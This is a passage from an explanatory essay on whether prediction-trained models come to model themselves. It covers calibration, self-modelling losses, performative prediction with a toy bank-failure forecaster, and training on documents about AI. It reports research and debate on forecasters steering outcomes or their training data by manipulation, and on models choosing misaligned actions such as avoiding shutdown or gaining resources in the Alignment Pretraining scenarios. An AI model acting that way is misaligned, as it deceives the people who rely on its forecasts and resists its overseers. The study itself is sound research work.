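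The evidence on small models conflicts. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested interventions at the line break in small open models, using 8,640 lines of verse. None changed the rhyme, although the same interventions did so just before the rhyming word. The paper describes early planning in these models as "not recovered" rather than refuted, because its methods might have missed a plan or the models might have been too small to make one. The type of task also matters. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), activations held information about only the next few tokens when the text came from a simple grammar, but about much later tokens in a task that rewarded working backwards from the end.

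A prediction loss can reward rhyme planning in two ways. Poets choose the middle of a line to lead to the rhyme, so a model with a good guess about the rhyme predicts the middle words better. Even myopic training rewards this, because the guess improves the prediction of the current word. Storing candidate rhymes also saves work at the end of the line, and the gradient from later words rewards that. Neither reward favors predicting a middle word *because* it would make the rhyme easier, since during training the poem supplies the middle words whatever the model predicts.

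During training, then, the stored rhyme predicts a poet's word. When the model writes its own verse, the same representation predicts the model's own output, which is self-prediction, but the loss only compared the prediction with what poets wrote. Claude 3.5 Haiku is weaker evidence about prediction losses than the open models might be, because its post-training could have strengthened or even created its planning.

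### Confidence before the first word

A base model may need some knowledge of its own answers to fit recorded ones. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, starting from a model's confidence. Suppose researchers ask a model for the capital of France 50 times and sample each word from its probabilities. They count "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer. The model is semantically calibrated if, at every level, its confidence matches how often its answers are right. For example, answers given with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time.

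The training loss scores individual tokens, not groups of answers with the same meaning, so calibration of this kind needs an explanation. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a certain set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Its mean log loss on those questions is 0.696, counting only which group the correct answer falls into. Lowering its confidence to 60% and raising the probability of everything else in proportion would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model's training should make such an easy improvement.

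But a language model never outputs its confidence in Paris as a single number that training could turn down. It has to make the correction one word at a time, as follows:

new probability of a word ∝ old probability × (1 − g + wg).

Here g is the chance that an answer continuing with that word will end up in the largest group, and w is the factor applied to the whole group. Going from 70% to 60% requires a w of about 0.64. A word that leads only to "Paris" answers loses about a third of its weight, a word that never leads to them keeps all of it, and the model then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The model needs its overall confidence before it writes anything in order to pick the right w, and it needs g at every step to apply it. Both numbers describe the answers the model is likely to give, and neither requires it to know which answer is correct.

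Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction of this kind would lower its loss, and that a small circuit could make the correction if the model already had the necessary confidences. They assume, with partial theoretical support, that training finds any improvement that is easy to learn.

This leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning and similar post-training can spoil the calibration, because they no longer minimise a proper loss. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before answering, can spoil it too, because the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the working.

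The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets each of mathematics problems and factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one comparison of three models from the same line, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences between answers.

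Chain of thought also made the base models miscalibrated on mathematics, but there they were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. The subject wasn't the cause, because the same models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately.

A further experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly. The researchers attached a small set of trainable weights to base models from the Qwen2.5 family and trained these weights to predict the model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The training needed no answer key because the target was the model's own behaviour. The model was well calibrated where the added weights learned this task easily, but not where they learned it with difficulty.

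This is self-prediction in a limited sense, because the prediction loss rewards the correction, which depends on the distribution of the model's own answers, including the wrong ones. The model doesn't need to identify itself as anything, and it predicts only a rough summary of its output, much as Maxwell expected. Whether an assistant can report this information in words is a separate question.

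The measurements may not show that the model represents itself. Once a base model is calibrated, how often it would answer "Paris" is close to how often a text like this one would continue with "Paris". The extra weights could therefore be reading an estimate about texts, which matches the model's own behaviour because of training. The chain-of-thought results don't settle this, since a model that can't predict its own final answer usually can't predict the correct one either. A better test would use questions on which the model's answers differ systematically from the recorded ones, and check which of the two its early activations predict.

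### An explicit reward for self-prediction

Developers can also reward self-prediction outright. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify examples and, at the same time, to predict some of their own activations. Their loss was

L = w_c L_c + (w_s/n)(â − a)²,

where L_c is the ordinary classification loss, a is the list of n activations in the chosen layers, and â is the network's prediction of them. The weights w_c and w_s set the importance of each task.

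Both â and a depend on the network's parameters, so the network can lower the second term by predicting better or by becoming easier to predict. Suppose an activation is 1 for half the images and 3 for the rest, and the network always predicts 2, for a mean squared error of 1. If the network halves the activation, to 0.5 and 1.5, and always predicts 1, the error falls to 0.25, although the network is no better at telling the two cases apart. Unlike recorded data, this target changes with the network's parameters, and the gradient rewards changes that make it easier to predict. A stop-gradient on a would remove that reward and leave only the reward for accurate prediction.

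Premakumar and colleagues expected this to make networks simpler, and tested it on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and the sentiment of film reviews. They measured simplicity in two ways, after removing the outputs used for self-prediction. One was the spread of the weights in the final layer, where a narrower spread means more weights are close to zero. The other was the real log canonical threshold, an estimate of how many dimensions a trained network effectively uses. Both measures were generally lower with self-prediction than without, across ten runs of each network. The threshold usually fell further as the researchers gave self-prediction more weight in training.

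The exceptions were the two smallest digit networks, which failed to learn the digits properly under the heaviest emphasis on self-prediction, so the threshold became meaningless. Otherwise, accuracy barely changed on digits, didn't improve on photographs, and rose slightly on film reviews.

This is self-prediction by design, but it requires very little self-knowledge. In the digit networks, the output layer reads the same hidden layer whose activations it has to predict, so it could predict them perfectly by copying them. The researchers suggest that networks trained this way should also be easier for other agents to predict, but they didn't test this. They compared each network only with the same network trained without the extra loss. They didn't include a version whose extra task was to predict something other than itself, such as a second network's activations, so the experiment can't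 show whether the simplification came from self-modelling or from having any extra task of this kind.

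## What does a model learn from data that describe it or its predecessors?

A fixed dataset can still contain a lot about AI systems. When the regulator's engineers retrain Sentinel, they might include an older version's published forecasts and news reports about those forecasts. The new model's outputs can't change these records, so the gradient still doesn't reward influencing them. But the new model may need to learn how the older version behaved in order to predict them well.

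### Text written by earlier models

Developers of language models already train on data of this kind. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and is corrected for AI detectors' false positives and false negatives. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least-connected.

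The Next Web (2026) reports a lower estimate from the Pew Research Center, which found signs of AI authorship on roughly 10% of the English-language pages it sampled in July 2026. Pew reported the share of pages that a single detector flagged, without correcting for the detector's errors, which may explain part of the gap. Pew's figure was more than a third for pages published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but it cautions that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and that these aren't a random subset of the web.

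If an earlier model wrote a passage by sampling each word from its own probabilities, training on that passage pushes the new model to approximate the earlier one, including its odd habits of style. This is because log loss is lowest on average when predictions match the true probabilities, which here are the earlier model's.

The loss also rewards inferring what kind of author wrote a page. Suppose machines wrote 24% of pages, and a phrase appears on 3% of those pages but only 0.5% of the others. A page with the phrase then has a 65% chance of being machine-written, and a model that infers this will predict the rest of the page better.

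Neither skill requires the new model to be connected to the author. The AI-written text on the web comes from many different systems, and a model can learn to imitate them the same way it learns to imitate lawyers or sports reporters.

### Reconstructing a forecast

Forecasts differ from ordinary text because people may act on them. Suppose the older Sentinel published a forecast for every troubled bank, "yes" (this bank will fail) for half of them and "no" for the other half. In the archive, 80% of the "yes" banks and 20% of the "no" banks failed.

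Half of all the banks failed, so a new model that ignores the verdicts can do no better than forecast 50% every time, for a log loss of 0.693. A model that sees the verdicts can forecast 80% or 20%, for a loss of

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500.

Suppose the engineers leave the verdicts out of the archive but keep the balance sheets from which the older Sentinel computed them and, for simplicity, that the balance sheets contain no other information about which banks failed. The new model can still reach a loss of 0.500 if it works out each verdict from the balance sheet. If its guess is right with probability a, whichever verdict it guesses, a bank with a guessed "yes" fails with probability 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a).

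| Guesses that match the old verdict | Failure rate after a guessed "yes" | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.686 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.647 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.573 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.500 |

On this archive, the prediction loss rewards simulating the earlier forecaster. Even a poor reconstruction lowers the loss, and each improvement lowers it further, so gradient descent can build the reconstruction gradually. An unused self-model, by contrast, has a gradient of zero.

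Training also rewards the new model for simulating the older forecaster's mistakes. Suppose the older Sentinel overlooked property loans, which the new model weighs properly. If depositors acted on the published verdicts, the outcomes depend on what the older Sentinel announced, however bad its reasons were. If the new model used its own better verdicts in place of the old ones, and the two sets agreed on 75% of banks, its loss would be 0.647 instead of 0.500. Wherever the two forecasters differ, training penalises the new one for assuming that its predecessor's verdicts match its own.

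To model itself, the new Sentinel would have to represent the forecast it is now computing and infer that this forecast will affect depositors as the old verdicts did. Training on the archive doesn't reward either step, because no bank in the archive ever reacted to the new Sentinel.

Maxwell, who argued that predictors are "dualists", noticed a further obstacle. A predictor might learn from its records that announcing an event makes the event less likely, but he thought this wouldn't help with its current forecast, because its prediction isn't available to it until it has finished. At best it could infer that some of its older forecasts will turn out wrong. Demski replied that the predictor might become predictable enough to itself to make good but imperfect guesses about its forecast in advance. The table suggests that an imperfect guess would help, but only where the predictor's own forecasts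 affect outcomes.

### Skill or influence?

The 80/20 split has at least two explanations. The older Sentinel may have been good at spotting weak banks, or its verdicts may have caused failures by frightening depositors. A new model can reach a loss of 0.500 under either explanation, but the effect of publishing its forecasts would differ. Changing a bank's published verdict from "no" to "yes" would raise its chance of failure from 20% to 80% if the split came entirely from influence, and would have no effect if it came entirely from skill.

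In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) work out when logged predictions can be used to separate a prediction's effect on an outcome from the effect of the recorded characteristics it was based on. They assume that a prediction can change the outcome for the person or firm it concerns, but not their recorded characteristics or anyone else's outcome. A panic that spread from one bank to another would break this assumption. They then train a second model that takes both the characteristics and the old prediction as inputs.

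The difficulty is that most predictors are deterministic, so they always give the same prediction for the same inputs. Let x be a bank's level of financial stress, ŷ the share of deposits that the older Sentinel predicted depositors would withdraw, and y the share they did withdraw. Suppose the truth is

y = 0.3x + 0.5ŷ,

and that the older Sentinel always predicted ŷ = x. Every bank in the archive then satisfies y = 0.8x. The records fit the true formula, but they fit y = 0.8x and y = 0.8ŷ equally well. Now the regulator deploys a calmer model that predicts ŷ = 0.5x. For a bank with x = 1, depositors will withdraw 55% of deposits. The formula that ignores the forecast gives 80%, and the one that attributes everything to the forecast gives 40%. More data from the older Sentinel wouldn't help, because x and ŷ would still move together.

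Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever predictions are deterministic, unless something else separates the two influences. They identify three things that can, the simplest of which is randomness. If the older Sentinel had added noise to its predictions, similar banks would have received different forecasts, and comparing their outcomes would have shown the forecasts' effect.

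Another is a predictor more complicated than the relationship it describes, which the paper calls "overparameterized". Suppose the older Sentinel had predicted ŷ = 0.5x + 0.5x², so that the archive showed y = 0.55x + 0.25x². If the direct effect of stress on withdrawals is linear, the x² term must come from the forecast. That term is half as large in the archive as in the forecast, so the forecast's coefficient is 0.5.

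Predictions with only a few possible values can also help distinguish influence from skill. If the older Sentinel output "yes" whenever stress exceeded 0.5, banks at 0.49 and 0.51 were nearly identical but received opposite predictions. A sudden jump in failures at the cutoff would suggest that the predictions influenced the outcomes, while a smooth rise would suggest skill. Extending the result to banks further from the cutoff requires assuming that the effects of a bank's condition and of the prediction are additive.

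The researchers tested these conditions on census income data, simulating the effects of prediction. When the old predictor was deterministic and linear, adding its predictions as an input made the second model worse at anticipating what a new predictor would do. When the old predictions included even a little noise, were rounded, or came from a more complicated predictor, the second model did about as well as one trained directly on data from the new predictor.

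The same ambiguity arises for a model that reconstructs old verdicts from balance sheets. It can learn that forecasts and outcomes are correlated without learning whether forecasts cause outcomes. It would need to learn the causal effect to steer outcomes. Even if it can learn that effect from the archive, it could apply what it learned to its own output only if it also identified itself as the forecaster.

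### Is reuse a form of recognition?

Hubinger thinks identification would follow without special effort. His argument from simplicity implies that if the data force a network to model itself, it will reuse its own forecasting machinery to do so. He equated this reuse with the special treatment that Maxwell had expected to require extra code.

Maxwell at first took the argument to be about compressing the dataset. He compared it to expecting the compression program zip to do unusually well on its own source code because it "already knows about itself". Zip has no such advantage, since it processes that code like any other file. Hubinger answered that the argument concerns the simplicity of the trained model, not of the data. Programmers supply only the general design of a language model such as GPT-2. Training has to produce everything else, including all the information about how to make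 predictions, so a second copy of that information would make the model more complex.

This answers the zip comparison, but Maxwell had another objection. Someone who sees a new stapler may assume it works like other staplers, which saves learning the same facts twice, while still thinking of it as a separate object. To conclude that one stapler keeps moving around the office, they would first have to notice a stapler each time and then merge those sightings. Maxwell suggested that a predictor may never represent its own machinery as a thing, and so would have nothing to merge with the Predict-O-Matic in its world knowledge. He asked Hubinger whether they now agreed, and Hubinger said they didn't.

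Suppose a model's forecasting machinery takes 1,000 units to describe, an instruction to reuse it takes 10, and a list of the ways the system described in the data differs from the model takes D. Two separate copies take 2,000 units and sharing takes 1,010 + D, so sharing is simpler if D is less than 990. The argument from simplicity therefore supports Hubinger on reuse. However, the 1,010 + D units don't include a statement that the described system is the one now running. Adding that statement would take a few more units and, on a fixed archive, wouldn't improve any prediction.

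Hubinger could reply that no separate statement is needed. Once the machinery is shared, anything that changes the model's forecasts also changes its expectations about the system in the data, and perhaps that is all identification is. But the model could use the same machinery to represent a competitor's forecaster built on the same principles. If identification means treating a represented system as the one making the predictions, reuse makes identification easier but is not sufficient for it.

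Two practical matters also weaken the argument. First, a corpus recorded before training can't include the finished model's behavior. It can contain only records of predecessors and similar systems, and descriptions that developers wrote in advance, so D is never zero and may be large. Second, most transformers run through their layers once per token, with different parameters in each layer. They therefore can't call their whole forecasting procedure as a subroutine in the middle of a forecast, although they can share parts of it.

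The two men also drew different conclusions from human minds. In reply to Maxwell's comparison with a neuroscientist, Hubinger granted that people have poor models of their brains, but said they have very good models of themselves and link those models to their own actions. Maxwell pointed to reports of people losing their sense of self through meditation or psychedelic drugs, and took them as a sign that evolution had added the self to a mind that could work without it. These reports are weak evidence about networks, because even if evolution added a sense of self to people for survival, training might produce one in a network for a different reason.

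### Discovery without a reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2019 that a predictor might discover its own situation even if nothing rewarded the discovery. He imagined a powerful system that looks for patterns in everything available to it, including its own processing. It might notice that it often pictures an elephant shortly after picturing a tusk. It also looks for analogies between patterns, so sooner or later it may compare its own processing with what it has read about AI systems and conclude that it is one. Training would favour searching for patterns because this usually improves predictions, and the discovery would be a side effect.

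In the comments on Maxwell's post, Byrnes saw no fundamental difference between a system noticing that its own thoughts resemble other people's and someone discovering gravity by noticing that planets and apples behave alike. His argument only works if the system can access its own processing as data. A transformer can do this to some extent by attending to its earlier activations.

Byrnes also argued that such a system might start to manipulate. Suppose its operators ask it to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is ...", and then train it on articles about whatever material it names. The two candidate answers are pyrite and hematite. If articles on pyrite are confusing and articles on hematite are clear, the scenario in which the system answers "hematite" may seem more plausible overall. Its answer would then depend partly on the text that would follow.

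One commenter replied that this was inconsistent. A system that is certain to see articles on pyrite after answering "pyrite" should expect them, however confusing each one is. Byrnes accepted the point but thought a real system might still make the mistake. If it believes x is likely and y is unlikely, and then learns that x causes y, it should usually raise its estimate of y. But it might lower its estimate of x instead, as people often do when an argument leads to a conclusion they find absurd.

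The same commenter then raised a stronger objection, based on gradient descent. If a system outputs a plea for help because it expects easily predicted text to follow, training makes the plea less likely, for the same reason that it discouraged exaggerating "Closed" in the bank notices. This holds even if the plea came from abstract reasoning, because gradient descent also weakens abstractions that lead to bad predictions.

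The strength of this correction depends on how often the mistake occurs in training. Suppose the system raises the probability of the first word of the plea from 0.1% to 10% and lowers every other probability in proportion. When the recorded next word is something else, the loss on it rises by 0.104. If this happened at every word, training would quickly remove it. If it happened once in a million words, the average loss would rise by only about 0.0000001, and the correction would be very weak. Byrnes expected such behaviour mostly in the middle of very confusing files, where the system had no good ordinary hypothesis.

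The objection also applies only to the manipulative prediction. If the system discovers that it is an AI and none of its predictions on the dataset change, training neither rewards nor removes the discovery. So the objection weakens Byrnes's case for steering much more than his case for self-identification.

By 2021 Byrnes was more optimistic. He saw the solar-cell mistake as one of many reasoning errors that a system would tend to correct as it learned. Like Finnveden, he saw no incentive for manipulation when outcomes were already recorded. He called guesses about such outcomes "postdictions" and gave the training of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, as an example.

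He then separated calculations performed *because of* their effects on the outside world from those performed for other reasons. Every calculation has some outside effect, if only heating the chip, but that is rarely why it takes place. Byrnes hoped that a learner trained only on past data would never come to perform the first kind. He thought it could recognise itself in a mirror and understand everything it was able to do, while still treating its own reasoning as a way of understanding the world and not of changing it. He called his argument a low-confidence hunch and admitted that the barrier between the two kinds wasn't perfect. People who suspect that they live in a computer simulation sometimes consider how to influence whoever runs it, although nothing in their experience trained them to.

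Hubinger replied with another argument from simplicity, that training might produce a model with aims in the world because that was the simplest way to fit the data, even if the aims themselves earned no reward. Byrnes answered that this was plausible for a robot, which needs foresight to do its job, but that a learner that only fits past data could do equally well without being able to plan in the real world, and would be simpler. Byrnes's answer fails if the abilities such a learner needs anyway, such as building models and searching among strategies, bring planning with them. Hubinger said that this was basically his objection, and Byrnes disagreed without much certainty.

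Hubinger's objection partly applies to language models, because planning can help them predict text about people who plan, as it does with recorded chess games. But this does not create training pressure for the model to apply planning abilities to its own outputs.

### Training documents about AI

Experiments show that descriptions of AI in training data can change how a language model behaves. The idea behind these experiments dates back to at least 2023, when Berglund and colleagues studied whether models act on statements they have seen only in training. *Social Priors* (2026) cites this work as part of the basis for a now common technique, in which researchers train a model on many artificial documents that make claims about the world, the model's own training, or how AI systems behave.

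Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much such descriptions matter when they are present from the start of training. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. One model received ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI by replacing the 9.3% of documents in the main corpus that their filter flagged. Two more received ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The systems acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These artificial documents took forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction.

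The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The "misaligned" action went against what the developers would want but offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Of the scenarios, 2,671 drew on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the researchers had written artificial documents to match them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

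| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The scenarios without matching documents are the better test, because the model can't have learned the answers from documents about the same situation. In those scenarios, stories of well-behaved AI still had a large effect, but stories of badly behaved AI had none. The evidence that gloomy writing about AI makes models worse therefore comes mainly from removing the ordinary text. That comparison is less specific, because the filter removed most writing about AI, whatever its tone.

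Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When the instructions also asked the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action in 9% of the matched scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on badly behaved AI was also less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. They trained only one model of each kind, all far smaller than leading systems, and a choice between two written options is a limited test of how a model would act.

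The paper calls its result "self-fulfilling", but the result doesn't require the models to recognise themselves in their training data. The researchers say the scenarios measure how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. A base model trained on many stories about trustworthy assistants will predict a trustworthy choice when the text describes an assistant. Once developers use those predictions as the assistant's replies, the assistant behaves as the stories described. This happens although the model only has knowledge about AI systems, and training never rewarded it for making the stories come true.

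A model can also pick up traits from documents that don't mention AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned assistants on short stories about people, including some in which a helper becomes harmful after an insult. Assistants trained on those stories also became harmful after being insulted. They picked up the trait from characters who were human but had a similar role. This resembles Maxwell's staplers, where one expects things that look alike to behave alike without taking them for the same object.

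Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, studied when models start to speak as an AI by following two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, through 66 saved stages of their initial training, and OLMo 2 through its post-training as well. First-person AI language became the default only with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a base model on a small set of example conversations. When asked to write its diary, the OLMo 2 assistant still described an ordinary human day by default, though it produced AI-style entries in 12 of 25 attempts when asked to write as a fictional AI.

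Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-word loss as the initial training but on different data, and usually applies it only to the assistant's replies. In a web corpus, "I" refers to millions of different people, and predicting it well requires keeping track of who is speaking. In the example conversations used for fine-tuning, the assistant's "I" always refers to an AI. A prediction loss will therefore teach a model to call itself an AI if the assistant in the examples does so consistently. Šekrst found that models with at most 1.4 billion parameters lost much of this self-description when they ran without the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant. This suggests that the self-description is more a habit tied to the assistant role than a belief the models apply everywhere. Larger models with more post-training may behave differently.

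If models learn about themselves mainly from text about AI assistants, their descriptions of themselves should fit other assistants about equally well. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found this pattern in 12 models from six laboratories, including leading ones. The researchers asked each model how often it would, for example, give up a correct answer under pressure, and compared its answers with its measured behaviour. The correlation was only 0.24, even when the models saw the exact test questions. When the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. A model with a good theory of AI assistants and no particular knowledge of itself would produce these results, but so would a model that has self-knowledge and fails to use it when answering.

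## What changes when predictions alter the data used for the next update?

Suppose the regulator stops training Sentinel on the archive. Instead, it publishes a forecast for a troubled bank, waits to see whether the bank fails, updates Sentinel's parameters on that outcome, and uses the updated model for the next bank. Depositors read the forecasts, so each outcome now depends partly on the parameters that training adjusts.

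*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gave this problem its standard mathematical form. In its opening example, a lender judges an applicant to be risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

### The term that ordinary training leaves out

Write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. An example z, such as a bank's balance sheet together with the bank's fate, comes from D(θ). The expected loss on data of this kind, which the paper calls the performative risk, is

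PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters now affect the loss in two ways, through the model's predictions and through the data. To separate the two, write p_θ(z) for the probability of z under D(θ), so that PR(θ) is the sum of p_θ(z) ℓ(z; θ) over all possible examples. The product rule gives

∇PR(θ) = Σ p_θ(z) ∇ℓ(z; θ) + Σ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p_θ(z).

Since ∇p_θ(z) equals p_θ(z) ∇log p_θ(z), both sums are averages over D(θ):

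∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)].

The first part is the change in the loss if the data stayed the same. The second is the data-shift term, which measures how a change in the parameters would make high-loss outcomes more or less likely. This term is zero on a fixed dataset.

On average, an ordinary online update follows only the first part. Treutlein and Hudson, who worked on the bank-run example, attribute this to the order of operations. Ordinary training differentiates the loss on each outcome and then averages the results. Differentiating the average loss would also capture the model's influence on the outcomes, and some other training procedures do include that term.

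### An accurate forecast with the highest loss

Suppose that when Sentinel publishes a probability p for a bank, the bank's real chance of failing becomes

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

If Sentinel publishes 0%, the bank still fails 20% of the time. If it publishes 100%, depositors panic and the bank fails 80% of the time. The only accurate forecast is 50%. The expected squared error is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.25 − 0.20(p − 0.5)²,

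which is highest at exactly that forecast.

For simplicity, we treat p itself as the parameter. The first part of the gradient is 2(p − f(p)) = 0.8(p − 0.5), and the data-shift term is 0.6(1 − 2p) = −1.2(p − 0.5).

| Published forecast | Real chance of failure | Expected loss | Ordinary gradient | Data-shift term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 | −0.40 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
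| 30% | 38% | 0.242 | −0.16 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 62% | 0.242 | +0.16 | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 | +0.40 | −0.60 | −0.20 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so ordinary updates push every forecast towards 50%. With a step size of 0.5, a Sentinel that starts at 90% moves on average to 74%, then 64%, then 59%. Its expected loss rises from 0.218 to 0.238 and then towards 0.25. Engineers who watched only the loss would think training was going wrong, even though the forecasts were becoming more accurate.

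Descent on the full gradient instead moves the forecast away from 50%, to 100% from any start above 50% and to 0% from any start below it. In both cases the loss falls to 0.20, but the published forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points.

The false forecast has a lower loss because squared error combines two things:

expected loss = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

Expected squared error is the sum of the forecast's inaccuracy and the outcome's unpredictability. Publishing a forecast of 100% instead of 50% adds 0.04 of inaccuracy but cuts unpredictability from 0.25 to 0.16. Log loss penalises false certainty more heavily, so the forecasts that minimise it in this example are about 83% and 17%. The real chances are then about 70% and 30%, so the forecasts are still off by about 13 percentage points.

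A forecaster has nothing to gain from a false forecast if its influence can't make outcomes more predictable. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with travel times. Suppose a trip usually takes 30 minutes, rain adds 15, and each minute the forecast goes above 30 shortens the trip by half a minute because some drivers go elsewhere. A forecast of 40 minutes on a rainy day is then exactly right. Nothing else is random, so the accurate forecast has zero loss and is the solution under both ordinary training and the full gradient.

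### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo and his co-authors give the two destinations names. A model θ_S is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

θ_S minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_S).

Engineers who retrained a stable model on its own data would get the same model back. A model θ_O is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce:

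θ_O minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ).

For Sentinel, a forecast of 50% is stable, but forecasts of 0% and 100% are optimal under squared error. Treutlein and Hudson prove that with any strictly proper score, a probability forecast p is stable if and only if it is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. They also show that the ordinary gradient is proportional to f(p) − p, so ordinary updates can stop only at a fixed point or where the score is flat.

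When there are several stable fixed points, the one a forecaster reaches can depend on its starting prediction. The newspaper's bank-run forecast had three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Treutlein and Hudson prove that ordinary updates with small enough steps converge to a nearby fixed point if the slope of f there is below 1. The slopes are 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. A newspaper AI that began at 50% would therefore drift down to 10%, while one that began at 70% would drift up to 90% and probably ruin the bank.

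Both would move away from 60% because small errors there grow, and this would happen even if 60% had the lowest loss of the three. The AI's starting point determines which of the other two it reaches. A forecaster minimising its own loss would also move away from 60%, so someone who saw only the finished forecasts could easily mistake the AI's behaviour for steering.

### How far a score-maximiser strays

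Work by Oesterheld and colleagues bears on how much accuracy regulators would lose if Sentinel did minimise the full loss. They consider someone who wants honest reports from an expert, human or machine, who cares only about the expected score. They show that for every strictly proper score there are situations in which the accurate forecast does not score best, even when the forecaster's influence is weak enough to guarantee that only one accurate forecast exists.

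If the influence function f varies smoothly and comes from a suitably broad random distribution, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except at the extreme ends of the scale. Other exceptions require special symmetry. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, for example, a report of 50% is both accurate and optimal under squared error. If the slope stays at 0.4 but the accurate forecast moves to 60%, the optimal report becomes 80%, which makes the real chance 68%.

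Their upper bound on the error depends on the strength of the influence. For squared error and two outcomes, it comes to

|p − f(p)| ≤ (greatest slope of f) × |p − 0.5|.

In the example just given, both sides equal 0.12. For Sentinel, the bound at a forecast of 100% is 0.3, and the actual error is 0.2. In simulations with two outcomes and straight-line influence, the worst cases matched the bound for slopes up to 0.5. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated influence functions, the bound was loose, but the errors were still substantial. On average, the reported probabilities were 0.10 away from the real ones and 0.15 away from the accurate forecast.

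A different score can reduce the problem when there are two outcomes and a known limit on the slope of f. For this case, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores under which the best report is as close to accurate as one likes. These scores have to penalize errors at some probabilities far more heavily than errors at others, and the difference grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. An AI trained with one might predict well near 67% and badly near 50%. The expert would also still prefer some fixed points to others. With three or more outcomes, no proper score works in general, and when the influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it.

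The paper's pessimistic results all concern an expert who maximises the full score. According to the paper, ordinary gradient updates, which hold the outcome probabilities constant at each step, lead to accurate reports instead.

### When does retraining settle down?

Many companies use one version of a model for a while and then fit a new one to the resulting data, rather than updating after every outcome. If the regulator did this once a year in the example with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, each year's best fit would be the failure rate that the previous forecast produced. The forecast would go from 90% to 74% to 64%, and its distance from 50% would shrink by a factor of 0.6 each year.

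*Performative Prediction* proves that this kind of retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε, the sensitivity of the data, is the farthest the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The number γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β is the fastest rate at which its gradient can change as the parameters or the data change. For squared error on a single forecast, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1, and Sentinel's ε is 0.6.

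Without a limit on sensitivity, retraining may have no stable model to converge to. Suppose an event is certain to happen if the forecast is below 50% and never happens otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 100% and 0% forever, as the mathematician in Demski's story described. The paper also bounds the distance between stable and optimal models by 2Lε/γ, where L is the greatest slope of the loss. For Sentinel the bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because forecasts between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. Stable and optimal models are reliably close only when influence is weak.

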